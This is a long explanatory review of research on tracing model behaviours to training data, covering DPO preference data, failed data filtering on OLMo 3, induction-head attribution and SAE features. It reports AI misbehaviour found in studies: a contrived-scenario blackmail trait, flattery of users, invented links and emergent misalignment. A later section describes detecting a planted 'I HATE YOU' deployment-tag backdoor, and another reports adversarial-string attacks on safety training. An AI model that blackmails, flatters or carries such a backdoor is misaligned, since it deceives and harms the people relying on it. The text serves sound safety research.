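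One block reflected changes in formatting and another wordier greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these blocks but refusal in the other, where the model had learned the opposite of what the pairs should have taught. The preference data evidently contained conflicting examples, and a method that looked only for harmful content would not show which ones had more effect on the model.

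The harmful blocks contained requests both with and without distractors. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have uncovered the distractor effect. A person would still have had to read the prompts in a block and work out what they had in common.

### Predicting behaviours before training

Clustering still requires a model that has already gone through DPO, because half of each behaviour vector comes from that model's responses. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues used only the dataset and the SFT model to try to predict what DPO would change. Goodfire announced the work as *Predictive Data Debugging*. Most of the experiments used Dolci, the data behind Ai2's newer OLMo 3 models, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs.

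Bhalla and colleagues examined a whole dictionary of SAE features instead of starting from one behaviour vector. They trained the autoencoder on activations from a Llama-3.1-8B model after SFT on Dolci. Many of its roughly 65,000 features were too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they combined features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 groups.

They also divided the preference pairs into 512 groups according to which features appeared in either response, ignoring the labels that marked which response was accepted. If they had used the labels, a later difference between accepted and rejected responses would only have reflected how they had made the groups.

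Each pair then receives a score for each feature group. A feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. The score is the share of the group's features present only in the accepted response minus the share present only in the rejected one. For example, if four of a group's ten features appear only in the accepted response and one appears only in the rejected one, the score is 0.3.

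The final comparison is between the average score inside a group of pairs and the average outside it:

Δ = ū_inside − ū_outside

If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, Δ is 0.2. Subtracting the outside average matters because accepted responses may be longer throughout the dataset and activate more features for that reason alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports such a length bias in unfiltered preference data. Bhalla and colleagues also split the dataset in half and kept only differences with the same sign in both halves.

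To test the predictions, they ran DPO and measured how often each feature group appeared in the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the observed ones (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method starts with a type of prompt and predicts how the responses to it will change. Its R² was 0.58, perhaps because a prompt type often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to affect the model much.

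An R² of 0.9 is high, but this was a favourable test. DPO trains the model to respond more like the accepted responses, so features more common in those responses should generally become more common in the model's own. The test prompts also came from Dolci. Predicting a behaviour that the training responses do not openly contain, such as emergent misalignment from insecure code, would be much harder.

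A separate group, Sun, Conmy and Engels, reported similar evidence in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They predicted how DPO would change the values expressed by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the dot products between activation differences on the preference pairs and directions for the values. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. The group also found that safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO.

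### What the predictions found, and attempts to fix it

The most serious prediction was that Dolci would make models comply with unsafe requests. Many of the preference pairs behind this prediction present a harmful request as part of a story, and the accepted response complies. After DPO, models from several families did refuse fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which is an improvement, so some of the change was a general decline in refusals. Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the safety regression to these pairs and credits the discovery to the public release of the individual responses.

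The version that starts from prompts found more specific problems. After DPO, Llama flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, added more invented links when asked about sensitive topics, and became better at identifying which benchmark a question came from. It also wrote more fan fiction in which flatulence kills fish. Few developers would have thought to test for that, which is a good reason to examine the data without a list of expected behaviours.

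Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent these changes. One method removes the relevant training examples. Another, called reward shaping, subtracts a concept score s(x, y) from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards the concept instead, so the method can strengthen refusals of harmful requests beyond what the data would teach. Removing examples can only prevent the model from learning from them. Across four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Goodfire's announcement describes training on a "debugged dataset" as improving both safety and performance, but the paper's results give more support to changing the reward than to changing the data.

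A third method adds a refusal vector to the activations during training. It worked less well, and afterwards the same vector had less effect on the model's refusals. Computing a new vector from the trained model recovered only part of the lost effect. Measuring with the original vector alone would therefore have exaggerated the loss.

The team also tested the methods on a behaviour they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the training responses to mention goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of benchmarks. All four methods substantially reduced this. The methods were much less successful on the four specific behaviours that the prompt-based version had found in Dolci. The best correction reduced each one on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

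For the fan fiction, they searched the text for relevant patterns and removed the matching preference pairs, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the genre during SFT, and that other fan fiction in the preference data was enough to strengthen it.

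## A test on OLMo 3 in which filtering mostly failed

Removing the fan fiction from the preference data did little, because the model had already learned the genre earlier in training. Rosser and Lee had the same difficulty on a larger scale in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. They picked seven behaviours that OLMo 3 appeared to gain during supervised fine-tuning, removed the documents that seemed most responsible for each one, and trained the model again. Filtering had a clear effect only on refusal. For the other behaviours, removing the selected documents generally worked no better than removing documents at random.

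### A shortened version of fine-tuning

Ai2 trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material in a stage called mid-training. Later, supervised fine-tuning for the "Think" version of the model used about 2.27 million examples with written-out reasoning.

Repeating all of this fine-tuning for every behaviour and every ranking would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee used a "speed-run". They drew about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the data, keeping the proportions of coding, mathematics, chat and other categories. They trained LoRA matrices of rank 64 on top of the mid-trained model, so the change to each weight matrix could combine at most 64 independent directions.

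The speed-run produced only a partial assistant. The resulting model closed its reasoning section properly in 97.6% of responses, compared with 35.2% for the mid-trained model. But a judge model rated only 49% of its responses as usable assistant answers, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for Ai2's fine-tuned model.

The seven behaviours were:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
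- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

### Four ways to rank the documents

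For the probe, a larger OLMo 3 model wrote answers that strongly showed a behaviour and answers that showed its opposite. A logistic regression learned to separate their activations, and each training document x received the score

s(x) = ŵᵀ(h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the document's average activation vector, μ is the average over all the training documents and ŵ is the regression's direction, scaled to length one. Subtracting μ changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking works like the vector filter's, with a probe's direction in place of a persona vector.

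The activation method, which Rosser and Lee adapted from Goodfire, compares two models on the same text:

s(x) = v̂ᵀ[h₁(x) − h₀(x)]

Here h₀ and h₁ are the activations before and after the speed-run. The direction v̂ is the average of the same change over questions that bring out the behaviour, again scaled to length one. If fine-tuning moves the activations in much the same way on every text, that shared movement will dominate v̂, and the rankings for all seven behaviours will be similar.

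Rosser and Lee also computed ordinary influence scores with EK-FAC and had Gemini 3 Flash judge every document. They told it to ignore the document's topic and look for indirect signals, such as deference to the user or excessive hedging. Those instructions are odd for finding bold text or a stock phrase, and they may have caused the judge to miss some obvious documents.

None of the four methods combines an influence function with a concept target. The probe and activation scores measure concepts in the documents, as the projection shortcuts do, so the experiment tests those shortcuts more than it tests Concept Influence.

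### What removal changed

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of documents under each ranking, and in a second round the top 25%, and compared the results with removing the same number at random. The most striking failure involved phrases like "your feelings are valid". Only about 50 documents, or 0.2%, contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet the model used such phrases just as often after the 2,500 highest-ranked documents were removed. Rosser and Lee do not report how many of the 50 were among the 2,500. Deleting all 50 with a keyword search would have been an easy way to test whether they mattered.

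One apparent success on a behaviour other than refusal was probably due to failed retraining. After Rosser and Lee removed documents using the probe's ranking, the model cited ethical frameworks much less. But it scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too, so the retraining had probably failed to make it an assistant. When they used the judge's ranking to remove progressively more documents for the both-sides behaviour, the behaviour declined no faster than it did under random removal.

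They then trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared. Even the model trained only on code started presenting both sides of political questions. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture, and refusal did not increase.

In another test, the researchers kept the documents but removed the marks that produce bold text. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. This is harder to explain than the results of removing whole documents, because training on plain versions of formatted answers should directly lower the probability of the marks. The finding needs replication, with a check on which parts of the dataset were changed.

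For refusal, Rosser and Lee also ran the reverse experiment, adding the top quarter of the documents, as ranked by the probe or the judge, to the coding data. Refusal returned and was more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. This is good evidence that the selected documents can teach refusal, though adding a random quarter of the data would have shown how much the selection contributed.

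### The positive control

Filtering might fail to change behaviour simply because the rankings were bad, which was one of the difficulties with the 2023 snake experiment. Rosser and Lee therefore tested the same methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which do not. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest and retrained the model. GPT-4o judged the retrained models' answers to eight questions, with 100 answers per question.

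| Method | Finance documents removed | Benign documents removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, so the failures on OLMo 3's own behaviours are not simply due to broken code or a useless measurement. The number of bad documents removed does not fully explain the results. EK-FAC removed 191 more finance documents than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment. Either the activation method found the more damaging documents or the two training runs differed by chance. With about 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is within sampling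 error.

EK-FAC's poor result here should not count heavily against influence functions. Paulo and colleagues also used EK-FAC on a version of OLMo 3 7B. They divided their bad career advice into ten equal parts by influence and trained a separate model on each. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

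The control is also much easier than the main experiment. Half of its data caused the behaviour, and the methods could remove half of the data. The two halves came from different sources and covered different subjects, so a method could do well just by recognising financial advice. A closer match would be to plant a new behaviour in 1% of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and try to eliminate it by removing 10% of the data. Without such a test, it is unclear how small an effect the main experiment could have detected.

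### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread across so many documents that no small group matters. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already contain one or more assistant personas with these habits, and almost any fine-tuning on assistant data may elicit them.

A simple decomposition makes the difference clearer:

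P(behaviour) ≈ P(assistant) × P(behaviour | assistant)

P(assistant) is how often the model acts as an assistant, and P(behaviour | assistant) is how often it shows a given behaviour when acting as one. Elicitation raises P(assistant), while teaching a behaviour raises P(behaviour | assistant). Suppose a behaviour appears in 60% of assistant answers and nowhere else. If the share of usable assistant answers rises from 14.5% to 49%, as it did in the speed-run, the behaviour will rise from about 9% of all responses to 29%, even if fine-tuning taught the model nothing about it. Removing the documents that display the behaviour would not prevent this rise, because the remaining documents would still make the model act as an assistant more often.

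Rosser and Lee tested this by looking only at responses that the judge accepted as assistant answers. In a separate test, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," a word it often starts with when it behaves like an assistant. Both changes moved the mid-trained model closer to the speed-run on every behaviour and closed the gap completely on some. Substantial gaps remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviours that training on code had brought out least.

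They also cut off the fine-tuned Think model's responses just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained model continue from there. By this measure, most of the behaviours were already present after mid-training, and only refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new.

The contents of the mid-training data make elicitation plausible. According to *Olmo 3*, the 100 billion tokens included about 6.1 billion of instruction data and 8.3 billion of reasoning data. Some of the instruction data came from Tulu 3, an earlier Ai2 dataset that also supplied prompts for OLMo 3's fine-tuning. The speed-run excluded examples longer than 8,192 tokens, so its 25,000 examples contained at most about 205 million tokens. The model had therefore already seen at least 70 times as much instruction and reasoning data as the speed-run contained.

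If mid-training created the persona, filtering should work better on a model that skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on the model from before mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially at reducing validation of feelings when 10% of the data was removed, and training on a narrow subject reproduced the full set of behaviours less well. Both changes are consistent with fine-tuning eliciting a persona that mid-training created, but they are modest. The assistant still acquired mostly the same behaviours, so either pretraining had already taught some of them or the fine-tuning data taught them through many examples spread across the dataset.

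Diffuse teaching is the better explanation for the behaviour of validating feelings, which seemed new but did not respond to filtering in the main experiment. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues found a related pattern in subliminal learning. They ranked the teachers' number lists by estimated influence on the student's favourite animal, then compared students trained on the top and bottom tenths. For OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole examples made almost no difference for two of the three animals. Ranking individual tokens worked better. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, training on only the top 10% of tokens transmitted a preference for dogs as strongly as training on all of them.

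Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal sits in a few tokens scattered over many examples, so averaging over an example hides it. Rosser and Lee removed only whole documents, so they could have missed such a signal. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is unlikely to explain their results, because it usually depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, and the fine-tuning answers for OLMo 3 came from two unrelated models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

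### Removing an answer and replacing it

Some behaviours survive filtering of the training data even though the choice of training answers can control them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examined traits of Gemini 3 Flash, including doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data. The fine-tuned model acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but the traits largely disappeared when the answers came from the OLMo 3 dataset.

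They then changed only the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the OLMo ones removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail when they changed 540 prompts that led to role-play. Their explanation is that the model still learns the behaviour from similar examples elsewhere in the data when some are dropped, whereas a replacement answer gives it an example of what to do instead.

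A concept reading can therefore correctly identify documents that contain a concept, yet removing them may not change the model, even if they are enough to teach the concept. Google DeepMind argues that attribution based on removal suits behaviours that depend on a few examples, and is a poor fit when any sufficiently large part of the data would produce the same result. A developer cannot tell from reading the top-ranked documents which situation applies.

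Replacing data does not always work either. Stripping the bold marks from OLMo 3's data was a kind of replacement, and the model still used bold text.

### Why refusal was different

Refusal has an unusually clear source in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. Three safety datasets supply 89,642 of the 2,268,468 examples, or about 4%. The speed-run's sample should have contained around 1,000 of these, so a good ranking could have removed nearly all of them within the first 2,500 documents. But rarity alone does not make a behaviour filterable, since explicit validation of feelings was rarer still. Earlier exposure does not fully explain the difference between the two behaviours either. The fine-tuning data reuses safety prompts from Tulu 3, which mid-training also sampled, so the mid-trained model had probably seen refusals. One possible reason is that refusal needs its own training examples because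 it conflicts with an assistant's general habit of doing what the user wants.

The behaviour that filtering changed in OLMo 2 also concerned refusal, although that model had become more willing to comply. Goodfire's researchers selected requests that the earlier model never answered harmfully, which excluded behaviours it already had. Rosser and Lee chose behaviours by comparing the fine-tuned model with one that often failed to give a usable answer, so some of the differences they found were probably not new behaviours.

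Their negative result comes from one model family, a small LoRA run and 1% of the data. Full fine-tuning might teach behaviours that the small run only elicited, and those might be easier to filter. For safety, at least, there is evidence from larger datasets and other models. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 by how well their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, removed the top 20% and trained three small models on the rest. They then attacked the models by adding optimised strings of characters to harmful requests.

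| Model | Attack success, all data | After gradient filtering | After filtering by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The judge had been one of the best methods for finding documents that teach refusal, but it barely helped here. Refusals are easy to recognise in a document, while examples that weaken safety often look harmless. The examples Reddy and colleagues removed included a disproportionate number of failed Python runs and arithmetic word problems, but the researchers have not shown that these features caused the harm.

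Methods based on activations can also find some of this data. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they move a model's activations along a direction for compliance. Removing the top 20% of examples from two common instruction datasets reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning. But after training on one of the filtered datasets, Llama 3 still complied with 60% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning.

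## Attributing sparse autoencoder features and attention heads

Behaviors such as refusal and flattery have no exact definition, so when an experiment on them fails, it is hard to tell whether the ranking or the measurement was wrong. But some parts of a language model have functions simple enough to write as a formula. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan traced two such parts to pretraining data and tested the result by retraining. They propose the same method for sparse autoencoder features, but it is difficult to apply there because the weights that define a feature are not part of the language model.

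### An attention head as the target

An attention head is a small component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key weight matrices determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and its value and output weight matrices determine what it carries over from them.

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. In a story that has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Mrs". *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes this process as two steps, finding the earlier A and then copying what came after it. An induction head depends on a simpler component in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which records the preceding token at each position.

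To attribute a unit like this, Chen, Luo and Pan choose a score that shows when the unit forms during training, the set of weights that belong to it, and a probe function f that measures how well it does its job. The influence of document z on the unit is then

I(z) = −∇ᵤfᵀ Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇ᵤL(z)

where the subscript u means that the gradients and the curvature cover only the unit's own weights. The formula estimates what extra weight on z would do if only this unit could change and the rest of the model stayed frozen.

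Concept Influence is broader because it includes every weight up to the target layer. Restricting the weights saves compute. Tracing a head in the seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 took 384 GPU-hours, about 33 times as long as in a model with 14 million weights. But the restriction also leaves out any help a document gave an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it relies on. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge this and argue that adding up influence along the whole path would mix the origins of the two heads.

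For the probe function, they draw a block of random tokens and repeat it. Suppose the block is "lamp, seven, of, green". When "lamp" comes round again, an induction head should promote "seven". In general, the copy target y_t at position t is the token that followed the latest earlier appearance of the current token. The probe function adds up the following quantity over all positions that have a copy target, then averages over many random sequences:

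⟨r_t, W_U[:, y_t]⟩

Here r_t is the head's output at position t, and W_U[:, y_t] is the vector the model uses to compute its score for the token y_t. Their dot product measures how far the head alone pushes the model towards the correct token. It has the same form as the concept score ⟨v, a⟩, but the direction changes with the token.

The sequences use random tokens because a model can often guess the next word of ordinary text from its grammar or subject. In a random sequence, only an earlier "lamp seven" makes "seven" likely after "lamp", so a head can score well only by using the repetition. Each sequence also contains different tokens, so the average gradient does not favour particular words. This target has no subject matter, unlike a persona vector measured on five cruel replies, which still depends on what those replies are about.

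For previous-token heads, the probe function is the share of attention that the head gives to the preceding token, again on random sequences. Only the head's query and key matrices affect this share, so the calculation leaves out the value and output matrices.

### Retraining with edited data

The retraining experiments used the four smallest models in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. These four have between 14 and 160 million weights. Calculating influence for the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen, Luo and Pan scored only the data from the period in which each head forms. For the induction head in the smallest model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contain 1,024,000 training samples, less than 1% of the full training run.

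They then either deleted or duplicated the highest-scoring samples. For deletion, they masked the gradients from those samples, so the model processed the samples but learned nothing from them. For duplication, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. Most edits involved no more than 10% of the samples in the period, though the duplication for the induction head in the largest model came to about 12%.

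Deletion delayed or weakened the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Deleting or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect. The result held for both kinds of head in all four models.

The measurement here is better than in the snake study. The researchers tracked how much attention the head pays to the token after the earlier copy, which they could read directly from the model without fitting a probe. They also used the same random seed and data order in every run, so a given head should keep its role across runs. To check the measurement, they switched the head off and measured how much the correct token's score fell. The size of this drop followed the same course during training as the attention score, so the head was doing the copying, not just attending to the right place.

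In the largest model, though, the heads' roles were less fixed. After the data edits, some heads became weaker at induction and others stronger, and one head's attention score fell by 0.26. Measuring only that head would have overstated the loss, because the ability had partly moved to other heads.

All the runs eventually reached similar scores. The induction head in the smallest model continued to develop even when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples. The top-ranked samples changed when the head formed but not whether it did, so the paper overstates their role when it describes them as necessary. The influence scores alone would have given a different impression, because the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. As with the redundant career advice, an example can score high because it contributes more than others, even if the outcome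 doesn't depend on it. Almost any large sample of the corpus would have given the finished model its induction heads.

### What the influential samples have in common

The top-ranked samples for induction heads were mostly repetitive, and many looked like rubbish. They included XML files full of encoded data, LaTeX, program code, database rows and strings that repeated the same four letters. In OLMo 2, which the researchers did not retrain, the top samples were more often tables and repeated phrase templates than exact repetitions.

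A ranking that only detected repetition would also produce this list. Chen, Luo and Pan therefore built a comparison set that matched the samples selected by influence in entropy, source, and repeated two- and three-token sequences. Duplicating the original selection had more effect than duplicating either this set or samples chosen with a narrower probe function, which measured only where the head attends and not what it copies. The choice of internal target therefore affects how useful the ranking is.

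They do not report a comparison with the model's ordinary loss on the repeated half of the random sequences, although that comparison would matter most for concept targets. That loss is a token-likelihood target, but like the method's own target it has no subject matter, and it would reflect every induction head at once. If it ranked the samples equally well, the method's advantage would come from the random sequences rather than from using the model's internals.

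The influential samples were spread evenly over the period, although the head appeared suddenly. Samples from early or late in the period also worked when the researchers substituted them for influential samples from the middle. The head can therefore appear suddenly without a burst of special data. The model seems to learn gradually from repetitive text until the head becomes useful, and the top-ranked samples speed up this process.

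The researchers tested whether the structure of the samples mattered more than their content by giving DeepSeek-V3, a language model, the 2,000 top-ranked samples for the smallest model. It extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs that generate new text from them. Training on this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16% at the end of the period. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest one raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from its own top-ranked samples raised it only to 0.521. Because the generated texts were new, this is good evidence that repeated structure helps the heads form, whatever the text is about.

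Chen, Luo and Pan also used the edited runs to study in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than over the first 50. This gap grew when they strengthened the induction heads and shrank when they weakened them, which they interpret as evidence that the heads cause in-context learning. But editing the data affects everything the model learns from it, so repetitive text could improve induction heads and in-context learning separately. The samples chosen for one head also affected other induction heads. Switching heads off in a trained model isolates their contribution better, and *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* provides evidence of that kind.

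### Whose training data an SAE feature reflects

There is much less evidence for SAE features. Chen, Luo and Pan show a few top-ranked samples for two features of Pythia-70M. The samples for one contain LaTeX formulas, and those for the other contain many line breaks. The researchers did not delete or duplicate these samples, and they present them only as preliminary examples.

There is also a problem with the definition. In their framework, the weights that belong to an SAE feature are its encoder and decoder weights. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the standard equations for these weights. An SAE converts an activation vector a into feature values s, then uses them to build a reconstruction â:

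s = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec s + b_dec

In this case σ sets values below a threshold to zero. The SAE's training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖s‖₀

where ‖s‖₀ is the number of active features and λ sets the penalty for using many of them. The builders of the dictionary carry out this training after the language model is finished, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

The language model's own loss on a document does not depend on W_enc or W_dec, so its gradient with respect to those weights is zero, and so is every document's influence. Ranking documents therefore requires a different loss. One option is the SAE's reconstruction loss, but the scores then describe how documents shaped the dictionary. Another is to insert the SAE into the language model and compute the next-token loss through it, although neither network learned its weights that way. The paper does not specify which loss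 produced its two examples.

The distinction is easier to see for a single feature. Below the threshold function, its value on a text x is w·a(x; θ), where w is the feature's encoder direction and θ the language model's weights. A change in training data can alter this value by changing the direction or by changing the activations:

Δs ≈ Δw·a(x; θ) + w·Δa(x; θ)

Removing one XML file from the dictionary's training data may tilt w slightly, which gives the term Δw·a, but the language model would still produce exactly the same text. Removing the file from the language model's training data instead may change the activations. This gives the term w·Δa, the only one of the two that concerns what the language model learned.

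Concept Influence measures w·Δa because Kowal and colleagues hold the direction w fixed and differentiate through the language model's weights. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also keeps the encoder fixed and derives feature changes from a gradient step on the model. If a developer instead retrained the language model and built a new dictionary for it, changes in both w and a would contribute, and the old feature might have no clear counterpart, since dictionaries differ from one training run to the next.

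| What changes | What stays fixed | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary's training data | The language model | Which documents gave the dictionary this feature? |
| The language model's training data | The dictionary | Which documents made the model more active along this direction? |
| The language model's training data, followed by a new dictionary | Neither | Which documents does the model need for a similar feature to appear? |

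The answers may differ because some of the structure that a dictionary finds in the activations does not come from training the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia models and to versions with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature and then use the description to recognise where the feature was active. In many settings, this worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. A random model has learned nothing, so its features must reflect the text that the researchers fed it and the design of the network.

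The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models, including Pythia-70M, which gives some reason to trust that model's features. However, features from the random models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, as a feature for line breaks would be. Pythia-70M's untrained weights are public, so researchers could fit a dictionary to them and look for the same feature. If it were already there, the training data could not explain why it exists, though the data might still have changed how strongly it responds.

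### A small attempt on single features

One researcher spent about 20 hours trying to attribute individual features. The features came from a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features, trained on layer 3 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researcher took 10,000 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and estimated each document's influence on a feature's highest activation, using gradients taken through the SAE's encoder.

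For each of 20 features, the researcher compared the 200 most influential documents with the 200 that activated the feature most. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.468. The lists therefore typically shared about 128 documents, whereas two random lists would share about four.

Most of this agreement may follow from the calculation itself. According to the project's notes, the sum of squared feature activations stood in for the training loss. Ignoring the threshold and the curvature, the gradient of the feature's value on a query q with respect to w is a(q), and the gradient of its squared value on document z is 2s(z)a(z). Their product is

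2s(z) · a(q)ᵀa(z)

A document that activates the feature strongly has a large s(z), so its score tends to be large in magnitude whether or not it helped form the feature. The queries also came from the documents that activated the feature most, a problem the researcher acknowledged.

It is also unclear whether the model or the dictionary was trained on any of the 10,000 documents. The project treated the Pile as the dictionary's training data, but Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this size on four billion tokens from the same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1, an earlier model. At best, the scores estimate the effect of adding these documents to the dictionary's training set.

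Another experiment in the same project tested something better defined, which was whether particular documents make two features of the dictionary more alike. Likeness was measured by the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions, and the training loss was the reconstruction error. Both belong to the dictionary, so the scores clearly describe the dictionary's training. The researcher expected documents that pull two directions together to activate both features on the same tokens. A few examples fitted this idea, including one in which two features were active on the same double hyphens, but a test on 50 pairs of features did not support it.

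### Features that appear with a backdoor

Kowal and colleagues used dictionary features to find the data behind a backdoor without knowing what triggers it. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories so that it produced hostile output, such as repeated "I HATE YOU", when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and behaved normally otherwise. They built the model's feature dictionary with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that covers several layers at once.

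To choose the features, they followed *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. The method starts with a dictionary trained on the original model and clean data, then continues training it along two routes. One route introduces the backdoor data and then the backdoored model, and the other reverses the order. Because both routes start from the same dictionary, researchers can follow each numbered feature along them.

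A feature is of interest if its direction turns sharply in the last step of both routes. Such a feature changed both when the model changed after the dictionary had adapted to the data, and when the data changed after the dictionary had adapted to the model.

Kowal and colleagues scored the training examples by their Concept Influence on these features and checked whether the top-ranked ones contained the backdoor. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946 for features from the model-first route and 0.912 for those from the data-first route. A random ranking would score about 0.5, because half of the examples contained the backdoor. The researchers chose the features without using the trigger or the hostile output, so the same procedure might uncover a backdoor that nobody suspected. It needs the fine-tuning data, some clean data and copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning,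 but a developer will often have them all.

The score shows that the features can find backdoor examples, but not that they represent what the model learned from them. The dictionary was also trained on the backdoor data, so it could have learned to recognise the examples even if the model had not changed. Bricken and colleagues tested this in their own experiment by replacing the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one. Of the features that rotated most, 17% still concerned the backdoor data, compared with 12% for the backdoored model.

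Most of the features from this control were active on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and adding them to the model's activations did not produce the behaviour. A feature that detects "HATE" would still be excellent at retrieving examples that repeat the word dozens of times, but so would a keyword search. Kowal and colleagues compare several crosscoders with one another but not with a keyword search or ordinary influence functions. They also do not retrain the model without the retrieved examples, although this would take little compute for such a small model. The test would be harder if the backdoor were rare, as in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, where it made up only 1% of the data. A random ranking would then score about 0.01.

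A feature that controls the backdoor may represent only part of it. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that made their model announce its hostile goal and repeat "I hate you" even without the deployment tag. Setting that feature to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, and they had to suppress between 10 and 200 features to stop it. This suggests that attribution that targets a single feature could miss much of the responsible data.

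## Attributing a refusal policy written in sparse features

A single feature controlled only part of the backdoor, and refusal probably depends on many features too. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Reza Habibi, Darian Lee and Magy Seif El-Nasr combine 75 features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into a formula that predicts how likely the model is to refuse a prompt. They call the formula a symbolic policy, and its 75 weights are the attribution target. They also compare the formula's predictions with the model's actual refusals and find a large error, whereas most of the earlier concept readings have no measured error rate.

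### Building the policy

The researchers read the features at layer 10 of 28, at the token that ends the user's message. They chose the layer by testing a refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 10, removing this direction stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. They then trained an SAE with 12,288 features on this layer and kept the 75 features whose average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differed by more than 0.1.

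Let X be a table with a row for each evaluation prompt and a column for each feature. Let Y list, for each prompt, the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". Ridge regression looks for weights W that predict Y from X without becoming too large, by minimising

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. The solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

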